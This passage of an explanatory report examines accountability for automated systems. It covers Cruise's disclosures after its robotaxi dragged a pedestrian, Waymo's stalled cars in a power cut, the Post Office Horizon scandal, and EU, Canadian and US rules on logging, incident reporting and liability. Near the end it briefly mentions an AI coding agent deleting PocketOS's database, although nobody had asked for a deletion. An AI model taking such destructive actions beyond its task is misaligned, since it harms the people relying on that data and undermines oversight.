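| Public Utilities Commission, 19 October | The full video and a written account of the pull-over | No |
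| NHTSA, report of 3 November | A written account | Yes |

City officials asked about the movement as soon as they saw the video uninterrupted, and one Cruise employee who was also watching it for the first time found the movement "very obvious". The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remember the full video playing, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel considers this dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have told the DMV about the movement in words.

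Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and a bad connection could not explain the omission. NHTSA's form called for a description of events after the crash as well as before it. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, but the senior lawyer responsible for approving it did know. For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and filed without legal review. Cruise described the dragging in the third report only after GM pressed it to do so.

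Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement, but no proof that Cruise's staff set out to mislead regulators. The firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Some employees told the firm that a colleague had called Cruise lucky because the DMV missed the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge makes Quinn Emanuel's finding harder to accept in full, although it concerns the written report and the finding also covers the meetings.

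### Three weeks before the fleet stopped

The day after the collision, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' detection of people near or under them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so another such injury within a few weeks was unlikely. But the staff already knew that a car could drag someone, and they had no fix yet.

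The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about the rest of the fleet, and that Cruise's silence about the pull-over had made the risk harder to assess. Cruise then paused its operations nationwide. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Newsday reports.

The collision and Cruise's response to it cost the company far more than its fines. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The fines came to $2 million:

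- **Civil penalty:** Cruise paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Motor Authority (2024) reports that the order required quarterly meetings with the regulator for at least two years.
- **Criminal fine:** Cruise paid $500,000 under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if it breaks the terms within three years, which run until late 2027.

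GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's cars at unlit traffic lights

The power cut of 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers at once, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights at major junctions went out, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

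Waymo had programmed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic.

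The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but its account does not give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. The requests caused trouble because they arrived together, though the total may not have been very high. If cars had sent requests at one junction in ten, 700 requests spread evenly over 12 hours would have come to about one a minute, which a small team could answer.

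Eventually Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It announced three changes:

- a software update that tells cars about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross unlit junctions more decisively;
- better emergency procedures, including closer coordination with the city;
- updated training for police, firefighters and other emergency crews.

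Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out the update across its fleet.

### How a queue of requests builds up

In an invented example, a taxi company has 20 remote staff who can each answer two requests a minute, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal afternoon, ten requests arrive each minute and cars get an answer almost immediately. Then the power fails, 60 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 20 a minute.

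| Minutes after the power fails | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The staff work at full speed throughout, each taking 30 seconds per request. If unfamiliar street scenes took them a minute each, they could answer only 20 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars would be waiting, and a new request would wait 20 minutes for an answer.

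Unlike the lease requests at AWS, which expired in their queue, a waiting taxi keeps its place in the queue, but it also takes up space on the road. According to commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, because if they answer requests in the order they arrive, they could clear a car to move while another is still blocking it.

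Ten more staff would keep up with 60 requests a minute, but five people could do all the work on a normal afternoon. Cutting the number of requests is cheaper. The company would need to eliminate only a third of them, because the queue stops growing at 40 a minute. Waymo's update does this by giving cars information that should make many of the requests unnecessary.

The disadvantage is that nobody checks those decisions any more. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that Waymo's cars can manage, but Waymo does not say how many involved human confirmation. The update also depends on accurate information about the power cut. If a car wrongly treats a working junction as part of the blackout, the mistake could be worse than a delay.

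### Approval steps whose requests arrive together

Any company that makes its agents wait for approval can have the same problem. Suppose 300 purchasing agents each ask for approval twice a day, and three employees handle the requests easily. One night a supplier changes its product codes, and at 9 am every agent has an order that fails a check. If each employee can review two orders a minute, the last agent waits 50 minutes. Employees who see 300 requests waiting may also start approving them without reading them, as people do with frequent warnings.

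The average number of requests is therefore a poor basis for staffing an approval step. The company should ask what single event could make all its agents ask at once, such as a power cut, a supplier's change or a faulty update, and test the step with that many requests. It can then prepare in several ways:

- **Group the requests.** One person can decide how to treat the new product codes and apply the answer to all 300 orders. A wrong answer would then also apply to all 300, so this decision deserves more care than a single order.
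- **Put urgent requests first.** A car blocking a fire station should not wait behind one in a quiet side street.
- **Stop adding work.** A taxi company can stop accepting new rides once the wait passes, say, two minutes, instead of sending more cars towards the same junctions.
- **Choose what happens if nobody answers.** An order for printer paper can wait until tomorrow, but an order for a patient's medicine may need a telephone call to someone with authority.

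Waymo's backlog is a weak argument against remote confirmation after a collision with a pedestrian. Such collisions are rare and usually unrelated, so the requests would seldom arrive together. By Cruise's count, its staff would have had to answer one such request in five million miles.

### Where stopping is safe

When an automated car's system is uncertain, whether stopping is the cautious choice depends on what might happen if the car moves and who else is affected if it doesn't. Stopping was right for the Cruise car, but it put some of Waymo's cars in the way of traffic.

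Suppose driverless cars have 1,000 minor collisions, and in one of them a person is trapped under the car and the software doesn't detect it. If every car stays still for ten minutes while someone checks, the cars block traffic lanes for a total of about 167 hours, and a stationary car could cause a second crash. Most people would probably still accept this to avoid dragging one person along the road, because the injury, unlike the delay, can't be undone.

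One car that waits two minutes for confirmation at an unlit junction does little harm, but 200 cars doing the same can block streets that ambulances need. A test with one car on an empty road would not reveal this problem, because the effect of the instruction depends on how many other cars are following it.

Where a car stops also matters. A car should not stop on a railway crossing even if its software has lost track of its surroundings, and one that stops in a tunnel may trap the vehicles behind it. So a deployer needs to decide in advance where a machine may stop, and give it a way to get there while it still can. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over, the manoeuvre in which a Cruise car had injured the pedestrian in 2023. This was sensible in the power cut because the Waymo cars were only stuck in traffic and had not just hit someone.

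## Post Office Horizon: accounting errors that went uncorrected for years

Horizon, the accounting system that the UK's Post Office introduced across its branches in 2000, made small errors in branch accounts for almost two decades. When it showed money missing, the Post Office treated the person who ran the branch as a debtor or a thief. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted.

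Horizon is automation rather than AI, and its calculations are essentially arithmetic, according to Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, built and ran it under contract. Mr Justice Fraser heard a High Court claim against the Post Office by 555 current and former branch operators, known as subpostmasters. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams is examining the wider history.

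### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Branch operators worked in trading periods of four or five weeks (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*). Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold at the end of each period. The operator then counted the actual cash and stock.

In a hypothetical example, a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes £60,000 over the counter and pays out £55,000. Horizon expects £15,000, but the operator counts £14,600. The £400 shortfall might be due to wrong change, theft by an assistant, or a payment that Horizon recorded incorrectly, and the operator cannot tell which from the count alone.

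People had some reason to trust the system. Accounting is one of the oldest business uses of computers, and double-entry bookkeeping exposes many mistakes by recording each transaction in two places. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash rises by £8.40 and its stock falls by the same amount. But this check misses a transaction that the system records twice in full, because each copy balances. Horizon's faults also arose when it logged people out, copied data between machines or failed to delete old figures, which had little to do with arithmetic.

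### How £8,000 became £32,000

In October 2015, the operator of the Dalmellington branch tried to send £8,000 in cash to an "outreach" branch, a part-time service in a van or village hall that the same operator runs. Fraser's technical appendix describes a fault that worked like this:

1. Horizon logs the operator out but fails to close a routine that began at log-on. The routine stays on a list of unfinished tasks.
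2. The operator logs back in and records the transfer of £8,000.
3. To check whether the transfer is complete, Horizon looks at whether the list is empty. Because of the leftover routine it is not, so the delivery screen stays open and the Enter key still works.
4. The operator presses Enter again. Horizon records another £8,000 and prints another receipt.
5. After three extra presses, the recorded total is £32,000.
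6. The pouch contains £8,000, so £24,000 appears to be missing.

In one place the appendix describes the extra entries as cash leaving the main branch, and in another it describes them as duplicated receipts. Only duplicated receipts would produce a shortfall.

Pressing Enter again is a natural response to a screen that doesn't change. Horizon's chief architect accepted in evidence that the accounts afterwards look exactly as they would if the operator had carelessly entered the same delivery four times.

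Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since 2010, 65 of them in the first year. The Post Office or the operators had corrected 108 at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that any operator had lost money because of this fault. Even so, neither company knew for five years that the fault existed. Staff had dealt with the mistakes separately, and Fujitsu's support centre had received one call about them.

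### Small errors, handled one at a time

The Post Office adjusted branch accounts by issuing "transaction corrections", and in many years it issued more than 100,000. A correction fixes one branch's figures without showing why they were wrong.

Another fault began in late 2010, when Horizon failed to delete some temporary figures. It added them to the same branches' accounts a year later. Fourteen branches were affected. One seemed to have lost about £9,800, and another to have gained £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies complained, and the Post Office wrote the amounts off without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The error returned the following year. This time a branch's complaint reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and engineers found the cause within three days.

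Rare errors are hard to recognise from a single branch. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day. If it got one in a million wrong, there would be six errors a day, or about 2,200 a year. Spread evenly over 12,000 branches, that is one error per branch every five and a half years. Each operator would see a single odd shortfall, and helpline staff would hear about different amounts on different days. Someone would have to compare complaints from many branches to find the pattern.

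Operators also removed evidence of the errors when they covered the supposed shortfalls themselves. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that many used their savings to do this, after which the books balanced again. An operator who paid £150 a month for five years would lose £9,000. Knight Capital lost that much in under a tenth of a second, and the speed of its losses forced someone to act.

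Fujitsu's engineers were better placed to see patterns, and sometimes did. One fault could record a cash transfer within a branch twice. In February 2006 an engineer wrote that it had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010 and that nobody had told the operators about it. According to the High Court (2019), when Fujitsu staff had ruled out user error on a support ticket, they too often closed it with a misleading code. Anyone who later counted the codes would have underestimated the number of software faults.

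*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 numbered problems, some of which did not affect branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 faults had caused lasting discrepancies. Fraser concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that confidence in its 2010 replacement was unjustified. Both sides' experts considered the version in use since 2017 relatively robust. The trial did not decide what had caused any particular operator's loss.

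### Who else could change the accounts

Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the operator's knowledge or consent. In the original version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if the operator had made it.

Fujitsu at first gave written evidence that it was impossible to insert transactions into branch accounts remotely. Richard Roll, who had worked in its support centre, said that he had done it. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that he was right. The Post Office had made misleading public statements about this, though the High Court noted that Fujitsu may not have told the Post Office everything. The Post Office could insert transactions too, but only through someone present in the branch.

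Support staff need some access of this kind because they may have to repair a corrupted account. But for years everyone in the support centre held a powerful access role that Fujitsu's own documents said they were not supposed to have. No log of privileged users' access existed before 2009, and until July 2015 the log showed only when these users signed in and out, not what they did. Staff also filled in separate forms for changes to branch data, but they wrote some of these after making the change, and in many cases the person who requested a change was also assigned to monitor it.

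An entry in an operator's name was therefore weak evidence that the operator had made it, and because logs were missing, there was no reliable way to check. This does not prove that Fujitsu's staff caused any particular shortfall.

### Records that the accused could not see

Amazon and Mastiff have kept their records from the public. The Post Office had access to a good record of what happened in its branches but seldom consulted it. Fujitsu kept an audit store that recorded the keys people pressed at the counter, and new entries could not overwrite old ones. The store resembled the audit log a company should keep for an AI agent.

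Operators could see only reports and transaction logs that Horizon kept for 42 days, later 60. They could print these on till rolls, but the printout for one busy day was so long that a witness used the size of the courtroom to illustrate it. Operators could find some mistakes from these records, but the experts agreed that they needed the Post Office's help to find others, because the cause lay in systems operators could not see.

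The Post Office could request audit data from Fujitsu, but it decided how to handle discrepancies without doing so, relying instead on summaries from other systems. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and some internal documents suggest that the price discouraged staff from asking.

In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a £76.09 telephone bill. The Post Office's summary data showed that the branch's operator had reversed the payment, so the Post Office billed him for the amount. He paid, but he denied reversing anything and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. When a Fujitsu engineer finally checked the audit data, it showed that the operator had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and if he had not, the Post Office would have kept the money.

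The Post Office argued that it could not open the audit store for every correction. Fraser agreed, since summaries were enough for most corrections. But he saw no good reason not to open it when an operator disputed a shortfall, especially if the operator faced dismissal or prosecution. Checking 1% of the more than 100,000 corrections made each year would have meant over 1,000 requests, or about £300,000 a year at an assumed £300 each. By comparison, Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the operators' claim.

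### Why complaints did not lead to an investigation

The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to tell it whether a software fault had caused a shortfall. The High Court's earlier judgment in *Post Office Group Litigation* describes a promised "full investigation" into one operator's complaint. That investigation seems to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that nothing was wrong with the equipment.

The Post Office also tended to respond to evidence of errors by explaining how Horizon was supposed to work. An operator named Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train other operators, testified that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals and that the money had vanished from Horizon. The Post Office's witness replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Fraser called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

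Senior managers nearly investigated further in 2016. On 1 July, after an article about the Dalmellington fault, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked colleagues for a point-by-point report. One of them set up an urgent review, then told staff the same day to "stand down". The Post Office redacted the reason from the emails it gave the court. That month, the board approved a strategy paper describing the company's IT as not fit for purpose. On 28 July, the Post Office's lawyers told the claimants that its investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches.

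The Post Office had a lot to lose by admitting that Horizon might be at fault. It told the court that the litigation was an "existential threat" to its business, and any weakness in Horizon would also have cast doubt on earlier prosecutions. Fraser found that its documents showed extreme sensitivity to anything that might damage Horizon's reputation. In such an organisation, more complaints do not necessarily lead to earlier detection, because the people who receive them have already decided how to interpret them.

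### The presumption that a computer was working

When a prosecutor in England and Wales relies on a computer record, the court presumes that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defendant can point to such evidence, the prosecutor has to prove that the computer was working properly.

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 originally required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repealing this requirement. Parliament did so in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was introducing Horizon in its branches.

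The Law Commission had practical reasons for supporting a presumption that computers work correctly. Modern systems were too complex for most witnesses to vouch for, and a bank's customer could not certify the bank's computer. Without the presumption, disputes over routine records such as telephone bills and till receipts could delay trials. The Commission also thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Defenders of the rule can also argue that prosecutors already have a duty to disclose material that helps the defence. On this view, the Horizon prosecutions went wrong because people withheld evidence, and a different presumption would not have made them disclose it.

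In 2020, computer scientists including Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas argued that the legal presumption that computers work correctly is based on a misunderstanding of software. Large programs always contain faults, and a fault may appear only in rare circumstances while everything else works normally. Horizon supports their argument. The experts on both sides agreed that its automatic checks could not catch every type of fault, and some faults stayed hidden for years.

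The presumption also involves confusing the chance that software will cause a shortfall in a given branch with the chance that software caused an unexplained shortfall already found there. A barrister for the Post Office suggested at trial that lightning was more likely to strike an operator than a Horizon fault was to cause a loss in their branch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month software causes an unexplained shortfall in 60 of 12,000 branches, and theft or human error causes one in another 120. A given branch then has a 0.5% chance of a software shortfall, but software causes a third of the unexplained shortfalls, which are the ones that lead to accusations.

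The most serious objection is that a defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and in these cases Fujitsu held that evidence. The company kept a log of known errors, and early in the litigation both it and the Post Office played down the log's importance. Fujitsu handed over about 5,000 further entries in September 2019, months after the trial had ended. The claimants in that litigation had pooled their resources and had an expert whose team examined about 7,500 documents. An operator alone in a criminal court had little chance of finding the same material.

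The two positions may suit different kinds of record. A telephone company usually has no interest in whether its customer is convicted, so presuming its bill is accurate does little harm. The Post Office was the alleged victim and often also the investigator and prosecutor, and the record came from its own supplier. In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose known errors, software changes and audit reports, and should have to prove the evidence reliable if these raised doubts. This would avoid requiring a certificate for every receipt. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the rule for software in criminal cases.

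### Software faults and human decisions

Horizon could make an account wrong, but it could not accuse anyone. People decided what a shortfall meant and what to do about it.

| What the software did | What people decided |
|---|---|
| Repeated a cash transfer when someone pressed Enter | To correct each branch separately without looking for a shared cause |
| Brought back figures from a year earlier | To write off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate |
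| Recorded an inserted transaction as the operator's own | To give many staff powerful access and keep almost no record of its use |
| Gave operators no warning of a fault | Not to tell them about faults that engineers already knew of |
| Showed money missing | To demand repayment, dismiss or prosecute without consulting the audit data |

Correcting the faults in the left-hand column would have prevented many false shortfalls. Different decisions would have limited the harm even with the same software, because an operator whose complaint is properly checked may lose a few weeks rather than their livelihood. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, accepts much of this in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, saying that many people made harmful choices over two decades and that the organisation did not listen to its operators.

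It is less clear who knew what, and Fraser did not decide that question. The inquiry found in its first volume that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults, yet prosecuted operators as if its figures could never be wrong (reported in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

### Compensation and the unfinished inquiry

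By 30 September 2026, compensation schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims, according to Lloyd. That averages about £120,000 each, though the losses ranged from small sums of money to years in prison. People wrongly convicted have until 31 July 2027 to apply. The government has opened an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. One program, Capture, was probably faulty too, and its users have a separate compensation scheme.

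Compensation reached victims slowly. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes an adversarial process that prolonged their suffering, and says that legal costs and repayments to the investors who funded the court case took much of the settlements. In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry made 19 recommendations to improve compensation, including free legal advice for people claiming for shortfalls (*Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*, 2025). A year later, LBC reported that MPs were still pressing Fujitsu to say how much it would contribute and when.

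Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in May 2024. The act did not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The DWP prosecuted about 100 branch operators over benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

According to the inquiry's figures, reported in Newsio's *Post Office scandal inquiry lays bare a second injustice* (2025), 13 people are believed to have taken their own lives because of the scandal and 59 contemplated suicide. Hyde gives a lower figure of at least seven suicides.

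Five of the six volumes of the inquiry's report are still to come. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote on 8 July that he was some months from finishing and had begun sending the legally required warnings to those he intends to criticise. The police are waiting for his report before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

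## Law and insurance: who must keep records, report and pay

Horizon's branch operators could not see the data that might have cleared them, and Fujitsu did not tell them about faults its engineers knew of. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep such records and report such faults for a limited class of AI systems. Liability law, supplier contracts and insurance, rather than the Act, determine who pays for a mistake.

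### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's duties on records, oversight and incidents apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety part of one, or because its purpose falls within one of eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

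| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ranks job applicants | Normally yes | Employment is a listed area |
| Model that judges whether a person can have a mortgage | Yes | It controls access to an essential service |
| Agent that issues refunds for an online shop | No | Refunds are not a listed use |
| Coding agent with access to a company's database | Usually no | Software work is not a listed use |
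| AI that trades shares for a bank | Usually no | Trading is not a listed use |
| Driverless taxi | The duties do not apply directly | Vehicle-safety law deals with it |

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these boundaries in May 2026. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), they treat bank accounts and mortgages as essential services, but not stock trading or premium credit cards. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a human approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the system is for. For example, a recruiter who approves every ranking is still using a high-risk system. Systems in the eight areas that do only minor work, such as a narrow clerical task, may be exempt unless they profile people.

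The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, also narrows what counts as a safety part. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for automation or efficiency does not qualify.

The high-risk duties would probably not have applied directly to any of the incidents described so far, even if the incidents had happened in the EU with the duties in force. Knight's router, the AWS address software and Horizon followed rules that people had written, so they fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was AI, but repairing a test environment is not a listed use. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, whatever their customers use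 the models for.

The high-risk duties also have not started. The Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

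### Records and human oversight

The Act puts most duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A bank that builds a credit model for itself is both provider and deployer. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
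|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging that works for the system's whole life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in some cases |

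The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and who checked the results, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. An employer could therefore log every applicant's score but not the instruction that made an agent change its scoring. The article also does not require protection against tampering, so a log that meets it might still not qualify as an audit log.

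Article 19 (reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal) and Article 26 apply only to logs under the company's control. If an employer rents a hiring agent that runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold all the logs. The employer then needs a contract that lets it obtain them.

Records must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, although data protection law can require earlier deletion. Six months would have been long enough for OpenAI, which found the spent test currency after 91 days, but far too short for Horizon's operators, some of whom were still disputing shortfalls many years later.

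Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also enable them to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. That tendency contributed to the ignored warnings at Citigroup, and a sentence in a manual is unlikely to correct it. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state is more useful, because a car that simply halts may be in an unsafe place.

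The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers the training, support and authority they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A company can prepare by naming the person who can order the suspension. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies instead show an organisational chart that names no reviewer and gives no trigger for stepping in.

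### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following, according to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Purely financial loss is not on the list of serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. They have at most 15 days, counted from when the provider (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious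 incident must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

Suppose a hiring agent starts rejecting every applicant who has taken parental leave. The employer discovers this on 1 March and tells the provider the same day. The provider has until 16 March to report, even if it does not yet know the cause, because the first report may be incomplete. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. If the agent had been rejecting these applicants since September, the employer would not have missed a reporting deadline, because the deadline is counted from when someone becomes aware of the problem. It therefore shortens delays between discovery and disclosure, such as the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, but not the time taken to detect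 the problem.

The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities first if the investigation will alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This requirement could conflict with a quick repair. Engineers can usually avoid the conflict by disconnecting the agent and saving a copy of its instructions, software version and logs before they change anything.

### The financial sector's faster clock

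Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set stricter reporting deadlines for financial firms in the EU, including banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies. It applies to IT failures whether or not AI is involved, so a fault in an order router that does not use AI could be reportable under DORA even though the AI Act would not apply.

Firms must report "major" incidents. An incident usually counts as major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds, such as costs above €100,000 or effects on more than 10% of the clients who use the service. Firms must send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

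In an invented example, a payment company learns at 09:00 on a Monday that an agent has been sending customers' payments twice:

| Time | What the company does | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Learns of the duplicate payments | Tuesday 09:00, the 24-hour limit |
| Monday 11:00 | Classifies the incident as major | Monday 15:00, four hours later |
| Monday 14:30 | Sends the first notification | Thursday 14:30, 72 hours later |
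| Thursday 14:30 | Sends an intermediate report | One month later |
| Within that month | Sends the final report with the root cause | None |

If the company had classified the incident at 08:00 on Tuesday, it would have had only one hour left to report it, because the 24-hour limit would come first. If it had classified the incident at 10:00 on Wednesday, it would have had until 14:00 that day. A firm that is slow to recognise how serious an incident is can therefore report late and still meet the four-hour deadline, though it would have to explain the delay to its supervisor.

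The AI Act avoids some duplication with such rules. A financial firm that follows EU rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank whose credit model went offline might report the outage only under DORA, but it would have to consider reporting under the AI Act if the model had discriminated against applicants.

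### Air Canada's responsibility for its chatbot

The best-known decision on who pays for an AI system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow refunds for completed travel. Air Canada refused him a refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

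Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a page or a chatbot provides it, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

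The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information, so a court might reason differently about an agent that signs a bad contract or deletes another company's data. A deployer would still be unwise to rely on that difference, because few courts are likely to accept that software is responsible in its owner's place. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. A customer without such a record may need the company's log to prove the same claim.

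A new EU product liability directive will make some claims against manufacturers easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of a deleted business database.

### The US Federal Trade Commission's position

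Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose". Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* interprets this to mean that developers who instruct agents would be liable. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, quotes a remark that points to the user instead: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

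When OpenAI tests its own agents, the developer and the user are the same company, but in the PocketOS case the model, the coding tool, the storage and the task each came from a different company. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) therefore distinguishes between the developer, who designs the agent's behaviour, the deployer, who grants it access, and the user, who makes the request. Each of the three may have created part of the danger.

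Ferguson also claimed that audit trails had shown supposedly runaway agents doing what people told them. This does not fit PocketOS well, because nobody there had asked for a deletion. His broader point still holds, since people had created the token the agent used.

Brinsa points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and no court has adopted them. In 2024, Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law with its product. He now wants to use existing powers, and suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

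In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. He predicts that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied, and he calls this a de facto federal standard. That overstates the effect of a speech, but a company without such a log would find it harder to defend itself.

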